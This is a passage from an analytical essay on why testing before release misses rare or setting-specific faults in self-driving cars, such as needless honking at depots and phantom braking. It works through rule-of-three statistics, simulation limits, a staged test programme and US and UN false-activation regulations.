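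There also seems to be no public evidence that any self-driving car on the road chooses its movements because of how it expects people to react. A few years after the Berkeley experiments, Sadigh wrote in the overview *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the industry commonly treated people as disturbances, like moving obstacles. Companies may well have changed their approach since then, but they keep most details of their planners secret.

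Waymo's more assertive driving does not show whether its planner relies on influencing other drivers. When a Waymo sets off promptly at a four-way stop, its planner may have predicted that the other driver would wait if the car moved first, or that she would wait whatever the car did. The engineers may also simply have shortened the time the car waits. All three would look the same from the street. Waymo could find out by replaying the scene with the other driver's predicted path held fixed, whatever the car does. If the car then no longer sets off first, the planner's original decision depended on getting her to wait.

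## Why testing before release misses minor behaviour

Replaying a scene can show why a self-driving car set off first, but only after someone has chosen that scene to check. Before release, engineers must find unexpected behaviour among many hours of ordinary driving, often without knowing what to look for. They can miss a needless honk or slowdown because it is rare or because the test routes lack whatever triggers it. The log may also show no sign of a mistake, and the simulated people around the car may not react as real people would.

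### Rare behaviour and the rule of three

Suppose a car does something odd with probability *p* in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance that it does not happen in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a test of *n* miles shows nothing, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* so high that it would have had less than a 5% chance of staying hidden. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which:

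(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a car that drives 300,000 miles without a needless honk could still honk needlessly as often as once every 100,000 miles.

A behaviour that occurs on average once per 100,000 miles is absent from 37% of 100,000-mile tests and 5% of 300,000-mile tests. In a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, it will occur about 20 times a week. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week by March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), enough for about 40 occurrences a week.

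The same calculation requires far more driving for fatal crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

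Minor behaviour is easier to measure because it is more common. If a behaviour occurs once per 100,000 miles, a company would expect to see it about 96 times in 9.6 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in under two and a half weeks. Even Google's small test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015, according to Kalra and Paddock, which is enough to expect 13 occurrences.

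But the software changed over the several years it took to drive those miles. Miles driven before engineers add a feature don't test that feature, so each major change partly resets *n*. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Again, no single version of the software drove all those miles, and Waymo could drive that many only by putting the cars into service first.

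The false emergency braking that led to Tesla's 2021 recall may have been too rare for testing to catch, even though customers noticed it within a day. If all 11,704 recalled cars drove 30 miles on the first day, they covered about 350,000 miles. Twenty test cars driving 200 miles a day would have needed almost three months to cover that distance.

Testing for this fault should also be measured in wake-ups rather than miles, because the fault arose when a car woke from certain standby modes. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer's car woke three times a day, making about 35,000 wake-ups a day across the fleet. If the 20 test cars stayed on the road for most of the day and woke only twice, they would have needed more than two years to reach that number. A test can therefore cover many miles but include few of the events that trigger a fault.

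### Settings that the test routes never contain

The rule of three assumes that the test resembles later driving. Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial shows no sign of a side effect. They can also apply it to subgroups, such as one sex or age group, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In that case, *n* is the number of patients in the subgroup, not in the whole trial. Similarly, for parking lots, *n* is the distance driven in parking lots. If that distance is zero, the upper bound is 3/0, so the test sets no limit for parking lots, however far the cars drove elsewhere.

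The number of times a test can be expected to show a behaviour is a sum over settings:

*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + …

Each *n* is the number of miles driven in one setting, and each *r* is how often the behaviour occurs per mile there. Suppose a car never honks needlessly on streets but does so ten times per mile in a parking lot full of cars like it. It would honk needlessly 50 times in five miles of driving around the lot, but not once in ten million miles on streets.

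This explains the honking in San Francisco far better than rarity does, since one neighbour reported a honk every four seconds. But Waymo ran a large taxi service before it rented the lot there, so its cars must have parked together somewhere. Perhaps the horn feature was too new for anyone to have noticed it at those earlier sites. Or the cars may have honked at other depots too, where only staff heard them and didn't see a problem. In that case, the test had included the right setting but nobody who would object.

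Some settings, such as a street where residents have lived with robotaxis for a year, don't exist until a company releases its cars. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf warn that a car's model of human drivers can go out of date as people get used to automation. They also cite a survey that found human drivers would "bully" self-driving cars because they expect the cars to be cautious. A company can't observe these habits before release because people develop them through experience with the cars. For example, the pedestrians who now step off the kerb to make a car stop do so because they have learned that it will.

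Bloomfield and colleagues describe a closed site, such as a military area, where nearly all the trucks drive themselves and the staff have adapted to them. When vehicles with human drivers arrive, the human drivers are the ones who behave unexpectedly. Software tuned on such a site might fail around them, just as Waymo's horn rule, which suited traffic made up mostly of human drivers, failed among self-driving cars.

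### Nothing in the log marks a mistake

To test a program, engineers need a way to tell whether its output is right, which software testers call an oracle. For a program that sorts names, the oracle is a simple check that the list is in alphabetical order. When no reliable check exists, or it would take too much effort to apply, testers call this the oracle problem.

Nobody can specify the correct speed, steering and horn use for every second of a trip, so engineers testing self-driving cars look for events that are clearly bad, such as a collision, a traffic violation or a safety driver taking over. A needless honk may involve none of these. The log records that the horn sounded for half a second, just as it would for a honk that prevented a crash, and nothing flags it for an engineer to review.

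Testers can only partly rely on the law to decide whether a car behaved correctly. California allows a honk when it is "reasonably necessary" for safety, which depends on the whole scene and is hard to check automatically. People may also judge the same behaviour differently depending on their position. When a car slows for someone standing at the kerb, the pedestrian may be grateful, the passenger impatient and the driver behind confused.

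For example, NHTSA did not judge whether each of Cruise's 7,632 hard-braking events was appropriate. A deceleration threshold can identify hard braking, but someone still has to judge whether it was appropriate. At two minutes per event, one person would need about 254 hours to judge them all, and would still miss needless slowdowns too gentle to reach the threshold. NHTSA opened its investigation after three collisions, which were much easier to recognise as failures than the braking itself.

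Companies can have people judge whether a car behaved correctly, as Google did in 2016 when its test drivers noted whether each beep was appropriate. This works when the drivers know what they are judging, but catching behaviour that nobody has thought of depends on whether they happen to notice it. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs them, and may dismiss a real warning sign as a false alarm. They add that engineers correct the faults that safety drivers report, so the remaining faults will tend to be ones that safety drivers are bad at spotting.

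Missed events also raise the upper bound that the rule of three gives. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that readers of a drug trial that reports "no events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If observers notice only a fraction *d* of the occurrences, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). Suppose safety drivers report one needless honk in 20, and a test of 300,000 miles produces no reports. The test is then equivalent to only 15,000 miles in which every needless honk is reported, and the true rate could be as high as one in 5,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would honk needlessly 800 times a week.

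Even an attentive safety driver can't tell whether a car's honking disturbs someone in a bedroom three floors up. Companies' published results don't provide this information either. Waymo, for example, compares its cars with human drivers on crashes that cause serious injuries, set off airbags or injure anyone at all. These are sensible measures of safety, but they don't show how often the cars honk at night.

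### Simulated people who do not react

Simulation lets engineers test rare scenes as often as they like. They often use replay, in which the software drives one car through a recording of real traffic while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Replay is very realistic while the tested car does what the recorded car did. If it brakes where the recorded car didn't, the vehicle behind continues at its recorded speed and hits it. An engineer who has seen hundreds of these collisions will reasonably attribute them to the replay method, and may overlook the one in which the car braked needlessly.

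In a reactive simulation, separate software controls the surrounding road users and makes them respond to the tested car. The simplest versions follow fixed rules, such as keeping a two-second gap. These can hide the problems that needless braking causes, because a simulated driver that always keeps its distance and is never distracted will stop safely behind a car that brakes for a shadow.

Newer models of other road users learn from recordings of human driving. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how well six of these models respond when the tested car departs from the recording. They built 2,636 scenes, each with eight seconds of simulated driving, in which the car took a different turn, shifted sideways or changed its speed. They then counted the collisions with the tested car that were another road user's fault.

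| Who controls the other road users | Who controls the tested car | At-fault collisions per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | A separate input that departs from the recording | 0.98 |
| TrajTok, a learned model | A separate input that departs from the recording | 0.14 |
| TrajTok | TrajTok | 0.01 |

TrajTok won the 2025 edition of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for simulated road users. It is a great improvement on replay, but it still causes about 14 times as many collisions when it doesn't control the tested car as when it does. One reason is that a model that controls every road user also determines what the tested car does next, so it can steer the others out of its way. Zhang and colleagues also blame the training, since a model trained to copy recordings meets unfamiliar situations as soon as the car leaves the recorded path. They chose scenes that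 force other road users to react, so collisions would be much rarer in ordinary simulated traffic. Still, the increase suggests that the model may not reliably predict how people will respond to an unexpected movement.

The challenge's own scores are more favourable. They rate realism from 0 to 1 by comparing simulated traffic with recorded traffic. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists the 2025 results, in which road users that hold their speed and direction score 0.40, the best model scores 0.79 and the recorded traffic itself scores 0.83. The best model has therefore closed about 89% of the gap between constant motion and recorded traffic. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a 2024 score of 0.65 for SUMO, a widely used simulator that relies on traffic models instead of learning from recordings.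 That score isn't strictly comparable with the 2025 results because the scoring changes every year.

A high score means that simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, but not necessarily that it reacts well to the tested car. Zhang and colleagues found that one model, CATK, matched the recordings better than its predecessor SMART but did slightly worse when the tested car departed from them. The score also leaves out most of the effects of signals, such as whether a pedestrian jumps at a honk or takes a flash of the headlights as an invitation to cross. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists its components as speeds and accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and their position relative to the road. The 2025 edition added running red lights, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style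 Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

The family stood at the kerb while a driverless car waited for 11 seconds. If engineers had tested the software on a recording of the same family in which a human driver went straight past, all four would have stayed on the pavement in the replay however long the car waited, and it would have driven off without incident. To reproduce what happened, a simulation must include pedestrians who wave a car on, change their minds when it stops and then step out. It must also run for longer than the eight seconds of simulated driving in the challenge, which would have ended before the car set off.

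Small errors build up when engineers run simulations for longer. In Lu and colleagues' model, simulated road users were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as recorded ones by the eighth second. The company's tests aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed this behaviour because its simulated pedestrians were unrealistic. It may have simulated many such stops and seen nothing wrong with them, which would be another example of the oracle problem.

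Lu and colleagues designed their model so that engineers can adjust how simulated road users behave, for example by making them keep their speed down. In an early version, 76% of the road users given that adjustment stood still. They scored very well on the measure of low speed, and only a separate check for stalled vehicles exposed the problem. The simulated road users therefore need testing too, and those tests also need an oracle, which is a way to decide whether behaviour is correct.

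### When it makes sense to fix faults after release

A company could argue that harmless faults are cheapest to find and fix after release. The arithmetic supports this for very rare faults. Testers would need to drive 30 million miles for a 95% chance of observing a honk that occurs once per 10 million miles. The fleet of 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined would need 500 days of non-stop driving to cover that distance, while Waymo's fleet covers it in under eight weeks with paying passengers on board. If the cars also crash less than human drivers, as Waymo's figures indicate, delaying their release by more than a year to find one such fault could lead to more deaths.

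Medicine also accepts that testing before release will miss some problems. Trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect, so some become known only once a drug is on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to classify how common a side effect is. The same caution applies to complaints about phantom braking.

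How good the bargain is for cars depends on the harm done before the fix arrives:

harm = *r* × *m* × *t* × *h*

Here *r* is how often the behaviour occurs per mile, *m* the miles the fleet drives per week, *t* the number of weeks until the fix, and *h* the average harm each time. The total harm can be large even when *h* is small enough for a company to call the fault harmless, because the other three can be large. In San Francisco, 16 days passed between the first honks and the first patch. If the cars honked once every four seconds for an hour a day, the neighbours heard about 14,400 honks in that time.

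*h* is also hard to know in advance. Most needless braking does no damage, but Cruise had about one crash for every 763 hard brakings. If a fleet of Waymo's present size braked that hard once per 100,000 miles, and the same share of brakings ended in a crash, it would have a crash roughly every 19 weeks. Cruise's cars had probably braked this way many times before anyone ran into one, and an engineer who looked only at those earlier events would have called the fault harmless.

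How soon a fault is fixed depends on whether anyone connects the harm with the software. Tesla's owners and Waymo's neighbours could report what the cars had done, but a driver misled by another car's automatic high beams doesn't know there is anything to report, so the fault can go unfixed for the life of the car.

A company that releases early saves the cost of a longer trial, but the people who lose sleep or end up with a bent bumper usually never agreed to take part. That is tolerable if a honk is rare everywhere and the company can switch it off within days of the first complaint. It is hard to justify when the behaviour is common in a setting the company could easily have tested. Waymo already had the cars and the parking lot, and it would probably have discovered the honking by letting the cars park themselves for one night while someone listened.

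## Tests that could find such behaviour before release

To find problems that nobody has thought of yet, a company needs several kinds of test, because each one misses something.

Suppose a company wants its self-driving cars to honk at a reversing vehicle two seconds before it would come within a metre of them. The company and figures are invented, but the function is similar to the one Waymo introduced in 2024.

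### Listing who might hear the horn

Before running any tests, the engineers list who might hear the horn: first the driver who is reversing, then other drivers, cyclists, passengers, people on the pavement and people indoors. California requires car horns to be audible from at least 60 m away. A circle with that radius covers 1.1 hectares, which would be home to about 80 people in a neighbourhood with 70 residents per hectare.

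The engineers then list the 24 combinations of four places (street, public car park, depot and private drive), two times (day and night) and three kinds of reversing vehicle (driven by a person, the company's own or another company's). For each one, they write down whom a honk would help and whom it would disturb. In San Francisco, the cars honked at the company's own vehicles in a depot at night, where a honk helps nobody. The engineers should stop the release if the rule would make a car honk in any combination where honking helps nobody.

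This takes an afternoon and needs no cars. But it can't show how often each combination occurs, and it misses any listener nobody in the room thinks of. Inviting depot staff and someone who lives next to a depot would help.

### Simulating each scene twice

Next, the engineers simulate each scene once with the horn and once without it. They keep everything else the same, including the random numbers that determine how simulated drivers behave, so any difference comes from the horn. This lets them measure the extra braking in following cars:

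*E* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*b*ᵢ(with) − *b*ᵢ(without))

*N* is the number of scenes, and *b*ᵢ is the speed that the following car loses by braking in scene *i*. If the car loses 3.2 m/s when the horn sounds and 2.0 m/s when it doesn't, the extra braking in that scene is 1.2 m/s. The same formula works for a headlight flash or a touch of the brakes.

Running the same scene twice, with and without the horn, also saves computing. Suppose the speed lost varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and the two runs of a scene have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 2² × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.9 m/s. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of 0.05 m/s, the engineers need 320 pairs of runs. If they compared unrelated scenes instead, they would need 3,200 runs with the horn and 3,200 without.

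An average can hide a few dangerous cases. If 1 following car in 100 loses an extra 10 m/s and the others don't react, *E* is only 0.1 m/s. The engineers should therefore also count the scenes in which the following car brakes harder than 3 m/s² with the horn but not without it. They should set a limit for that count before the first run, so that nobody adjusts it to fit the result. Exceeding the limit would stop the release, as would any collision that happens only with the horn.

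Simulation is good at exposing logical errors in the rule for when a car honks, such as one that makes two cars from the same company honk at each other. It doesn't reliably predict what a startled person will do, because simulated drivers may not respond to sound at all.

### Running the horn silently on real streets

In a silent trial, the new software runs on cars in normal service and decides when to honk, but the horn stays quiet. The car records each decision with several seconds of video from before and after. Google did something similar in 2016, when it played the horn only inside its test cars. Since a silent trial disturbs nobody, a company can run it for hundreds of thousands of miles.

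The trial provides two simple measures. One is the number of signals per 1,000 miles, and the other is the share that reviewers judge needless after watching the video. These are invented results from 400,000 miles:

| Setting | Miles | Silent honks | Honks per 1,000 miles | Judged needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | 399,000 | 240 | 0.6 | 60 (25%) |
| Depots | 1,000 | 360 | 360 | 360 (100%) |
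| Total | 400,000 | 600 | 1.5 | 420 (70%) |

An overall rate of 1.5 honks per 1,000 miles makes a serious problem in the depots look harmless. Even the depot rate per mile is hard to interpret, because cars there barely move. Honks per night at one address would better reflect what the neighbours hear. If all 360 honks came from a single depot over 20 nights, the neighbours would have heard 18 a night.

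Reviewers also need a definition of "needless", because a honk can be reasonable when it sounds and still turn out to be unnecessary if the other driver was about to stop anyway. They should therefore judge each video twice, first up to the moment of the decision and then to the end. Because the horn was silent, the second viewing shows what the reversing driver did without a warning.

Two people should judge each video independently. Suppose they agree on 80% of the street videos and each calls a quarter of them needless. That sounds reliable, but they would agree on 62.5% by chance alone (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the highest possible agreement above chance:

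(0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47

A perfect score is 1, so 0.47 is only moderate. The company should sharpen its definition before it relies on the figure of 25%.

The depot results would stop this release. A high share of needless honks on streets could also stop it. But because the car doesn't sound its horn in a silent trial, the trial can't show how people would respond, or reveal chains in which one car's honk makes another car react.

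The method is more limited for functions that move the car. If the new software decides to brake but the car keeps going, the rest of the recording shows a situation that braking would have avoided or changed, so only the software's first decision in each scene is informative.

### Filling a track with the company's own cars

To find chain reactions, a company can have 30 of its cars park, queue and leave on a closed track, as they would on a busy night, with their horns switched on. The track should include the road outside the mock depot, since Waymo's first patch apparently did not cover the queue that formed there.

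Engineers can repeat the test with different numbers of cars to see how quickly the honking grows. If 10 cars honk 40 times an hour and 20 cars honk 150 times, the growth exponent is:

ln(150/40) / ln(20/10) ≈ 1.9

This is close to 2, the exponent for a lot where any car can meet any other. At 1.9, a lot with 60 cars would produce about 1,200 honks an hour, although such an extrapolation is not very reliable.

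Another useful number is *R*, the average number of further honks that each honk directly sets off. If *R* is below 1, one honk leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) honks, including the first. That is 2 honks if *R* is 0.5 and 5 if it is 0.8. If *R* is 1 or more, the chain can continue until no cars are left to respond.

When a company tests its cars together on a track, a honk between two of them doesn't help anyone, so even one is a reason to hold the release until engineers understand why it happened. Engineers can measure how loud the honks would be for neighbours by placing microphones as far from the cars as the nearest bedroom window would be. The test can't show how people outside the company will behave, because every car on the track runs the same software and every person there works for the company.

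### Testing with people who don't expect a honk

The horn is meant to make a person stop, and only a test with people can show whether it does. The company could invite 60 drivers to a track and tell them they are trying out a parking camera. Each driver would reverse out of a space several times while a soft dummy car approached from behind, and the horn would sound on half the runs. An ethics board would have to approve the cover story, and the researchers would explain the real purpose afterwards.

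Sensors record how quickly each driver brakes and whether she presses the wrong pedal. Interviewers then ask her what she thought the honk meant. Researchers should analyse her response to the first honk she hears separately, because she will expect the later ones. Other participants can walk past as pedestrians so that the researchers can see whether any freeze in the car's path.

The release should stop if drivers don't brake sooner with the horn, or if the horn makes some of them do something dangerous. Even if all 60 respond safely, the true rate of dangerous responses could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three. The test also can't show what happens after months of exposure, when people may have learned to ignore the horn, or how the horn affects residents who are trying to sleep.

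### Releasing the horn to a few cars

The company then randomly assigns 100 cars that work in the same districts to two groups of 50, one with the horn switched on and the other with it in silent mode. Both groups record the same triggers, and their rear sensors measure how hard following cars brake after each one. The company can then compare how real drivers react with and without the horn.

Small effects take a long time to detect. At 0.6 triggers per 1,000 miles, each group needs about 333,000 miles to collect 200 triggers, which takes 33 days if it has 50 cars that each drive 200 miles a day. Suppose following cars brake hard after 12 of the 200 triggers where the horn sounds and 8 of the 200 where it stays silent. The difference is 2 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +6, so the horn may have had no effect. The company would need about five times as much data,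 or more than five months of driving, to distinguish this difference from chance.

The company should stop the release at once if the honk contributes to a collision, or if the cars honk much more often than they did in the silent trial, which would suggest that the horn itself is causing more honking. A release of 50 cars spread over a city can't show what happens when many of them park together, so the company should check the depots again each time it doubles the number of cars.

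From the first day, the company should display a phone number at every depot and match each complaint to the cars' records by time and place. If it confirms even one complaint about repeated honking at night, it should switch off the cars' horns at that site while engineers investigate.

Complaints are much more likely to reveal noise than confusion on the road. If 1 in 50 people disturbed by a honk complains, a honk that wakes 80 residents has an 80% chance of producing at least one complaint, while one that startles a single driver has a 2% chance. A driver who braked needlessly may also never find out which car honked.

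### Steel plates and parked cars

Official tests for needless signals are far narrower. The best-developed ones cover false braking but not the horn. FMVSS 127, a US federal safety standard, will require automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, contains two tests for false activation.

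In one test for unnecessary braking, a car travels at 80 km/h towards a steel plate like those that road crews lay over trenches. The plate is 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick. A car can safely drive over it, but the metal may look like an obstacle to radar. In a second test, the car drives at the same speed between two dummy cars that stand 4.5 m apart.

Testers run both tests with and without manual braking. Without manual braking, the car holds its speed from five seconds before the plate or gap, about 111 m away. With manual braking, the tester lifts off the accelerator 2.1 seconds before the plate or gap and starts braking at 1.1 seconds, about 24 m away, using a pedal setting that normally slows the car by 0.4 g on average. This version can catch software that wrongly strengthens a driver's braking because it expects a crash.

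The car passes if its software adds less than 0.25 g to the peak deceleration that the driver's braking would produce. At just under 0.25 g, a car loses about 11 mph in two seconds, so it could slow down within the range that Tesla owners typically complained about and still pass. A car that suddenly dropped from 80 to 69 mph, as one owner reported, would fail.

The tests also leave out many of the conditions in which people reported phantom braking. Testers don't drive under bridges or overhead signs, in rain, or towards a low sun. No car follows the test car, so nobody measures the effect on traffic behind. The tests allow a false collision warning as long as the car doesn't brake too hard. *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking* describes earlier US tests for trucks and buses that used the same two scenes but counted any warning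 as a false positive.

The US tests have one advantage: they could catch an adaptive cruise control system that brakes for the plate. Testers can leave the system on, and the 0.25 g limit applies to automatic braking by the vehicle as a whole. But a few clean runs reveal little about rare errors. After ten clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

The automatic emergency braking standard applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Small manufacturers would have until 2032. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* treats the delay as settled, but the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

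NHTSA's reasons have little to do with false braking. Its tests of 2025 models found that emergency braking performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. In the notice quoted by Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify their vehicles in time and so unable to sell them.

The car industry connects the US safety standard FMVSS 127 with needless braking. John Bozzella, who leads the main US trade group for carmakers, argues that unless the standard undergoes major changes, it will make cars behave erratically and confuse drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. His group sued to block the standard in January 2025. The court put the case on hold in February 2025, and it hadn't resumed by spring 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

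His concern is plausible. The rule requires a car to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. Braking at 0.8 g, the car needs about 31 m to stop, so it has to start at least 1.4 seconds before it would hit the vehicle. The driver may still be planning to steer around the vehicle at that point, and would find the braking needless. But the trade group has an interest in a weaker standard, and NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Better false-activation tests would address the problem without giving up those benefits.

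### The false-reaction test in UN Regulation 152

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) covers emergency braking in cars and vans in countries that accept UN vehicle approvals, including those in the European Union. Its original version required manufacturers to avoid automatic braking "where the driver would not recognise an impending collision". According to its introduction, false warnings and braking should not become so common that drivers switch the system off. This aim is sensible, but it doesn't address the safety of the car behind.

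The original test also used two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The test car drove for at least 60 m at a constant speed and passed between them. It failed if it gave a collision warning or started emergency braking. A similar test used a pedestrian dummy standing 1 m to the side of the car's path.

Japan objected that the scenes came from a regulation for heavy vehicles and that nobody had checked whether they suited city cars, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. A revised version took effect on 30 September 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*.

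The later text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) instead requires a manufacturer to explain how its system avoids false reactions in several types of scene and to provide evidence from simulations, test tracks or real roads. The technical service, an organisation that checks vehicles for the approval authority, can ask for a demonstration if it considers one necessary.

The scenes are more realistic than the old ones. In one, the test car turns at a junction in front of an oncoming car that has stopped. In another, the car ahead slows from 40 to 10 km/h to turn off, and the test car continues straight. In a third, there is a tight bend with a guardrail and a parked car, pedestrian dummy or bicycle dummy just beyond it. The test car seems to be heading for the object until it follows the bend. American truck drivers have complained of false braking in much the same situation,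 according to Land Line.

The UN's instructions for these scenes give speeds and distances as guidance but set no limit on braking like the 0.25 g in the American standard, FMVSS 127. Whether a car passes depends partly on the technical service's judgement. The American test is easier to check but covers less of what drivers encounter. A better test would combine the UN's scenes with a numerical braking limit and a second car following behind.

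Regulation 152 is in force, but governments are still working on it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists documents from 2025, including a French paper on false activation and proposals to adapt the regulation to vehicles with automated driving systems.

### What developers publish

Developers publish much more about crashes than about minor behaviour. Waymo has described the methods it uses to decide whether software is ready for release, including hazard analysis, staged collision scenarios and simulated driving. These could expose a needless honk, but the company's public safety results don't include honks per 1,000 miles or the share of honks that reviewers consider needless.

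Google was unusually open about a minor function in its 2016 account of its horn training, but it gave no error rate there and no standard that the software had to meet.

Detailed figures on needless braking, such as those for Tesla and Cruise, have mostly come out because NHTSA asked for them, years after the cars began driving on public roads.

NHTSA had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme for evaluating automated vehicles and making information about them more transparent, which might have encouraged more openness. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies could still choose to publish the three measures from the test programme for a new horn or braking function, without revealing how their software works.

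Companies could improve their published figures without improving their cars. A company that counts only honks on public streets would look better than one that also counts those in its depots. A company could also report a low share of needless honks by telling reviewers to call a honk needless only when no vehicle was moving nearby. Companies would therefore have to publish the settings, the miles driven in each and the reviewers' definition of a needless honk along with the figures.

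### Which rules apply after release

NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting covers only crashes, including other people's collisions to which a self-driving car's braking or other behaviour allegedly contributed. A slowdown that makes one following car hit another can therefore count. A slowdown in which everyone stops in time doesn't count, and neither does a honk that only wakes people up.

NHTSA can also investigate a possible safety defect when there has been no crash, as it did with Tesla's phantom braking. This route is better suited to needless braking, but it depends on people noticing and reporting a pattern. Honking at night is unlikely to qualify unless it creates a danger on the road.

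Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a company when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Needless honking could lead to a notice, because the Vehicle Code restricts use of the horn. So could a needless stop that blocks traffic.

An officer has to witness the behaviour or learn about it, though, and few officers will be near a depot at 4 a.m. The horn rule also may not apply in a private parking lot, and gentle but needless braking would rarely break a specific traffic law. California's system is therefore likely to catch conspicuous behaviour on public streets and miss most of the rest.

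The planned UN regulation on automated driving could cover more, because its draft would require companies to manage safety systematically and monitor their cars in service. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026, and the final vote was planned for June. UN regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one would not apply before 2027 even if it passed in June. It focuses on safety, so it is more relevant to hard braking than to noise.

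The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so it does not yet govern cars at the end of 2026.

The Act also requires self-driving cars to drive legally. Needless honking in a built-up area at night breaks a British regulation, so it could matter to the authorities even if it is harmless. A needless slowdown would be harder to classify as legal or illegal, unless it amounted to careless driving or put someone at risk.

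### What a quieter horn would cost

Removing the horn function would prevent every needless honk, but it would also remove the useful warnings. In the street results from the silent trial, reviewers judged 60 of the 240 honks needless, and the other 180 seemed useful. If, for example, shortening the prediction time from two seconds to one removed 50 needless honks and 20 useful ones, 10 needless and 160 useful honks would remain.

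If 1 in 50 useful honks prevents a minor collision, losing 20 of them causes 0.4 extra collisions. The company therefore avoids 125 needless honks for each extra collision. On a busy street in the daytime, most people would probably accept 125 honks to prevent a dented bumper, and certainly to prevent an injury. At night, with 80 residents in earshot, the same honks create 10,000 chances to wake someone. The company could reasonably keep the two-second rule during the day and use the shorter one at night.

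The signal could also be quieter, like the two soft pips that Google described in 2016. That would reduce the disturbance without reducing the number of warnings, as long as drivers in closed cars can still hear them. The test with 60 drivers could compare the two sounds.

Complaints from residents woken by horns will tend to push companies towards making their cars honk too little. A driver who backs into a self-driving car doesn't know that an earlier version would have warned her, so she won't complain about the change. To detect this problem, the company has to keep the old rule running without sounding the horn and check how often it would have honked before a collision.

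At the depots, stopping the company's cars from honking at each other would remove all 360 needless honks without removing any useful ones, so this trade-off doesn't arise there.
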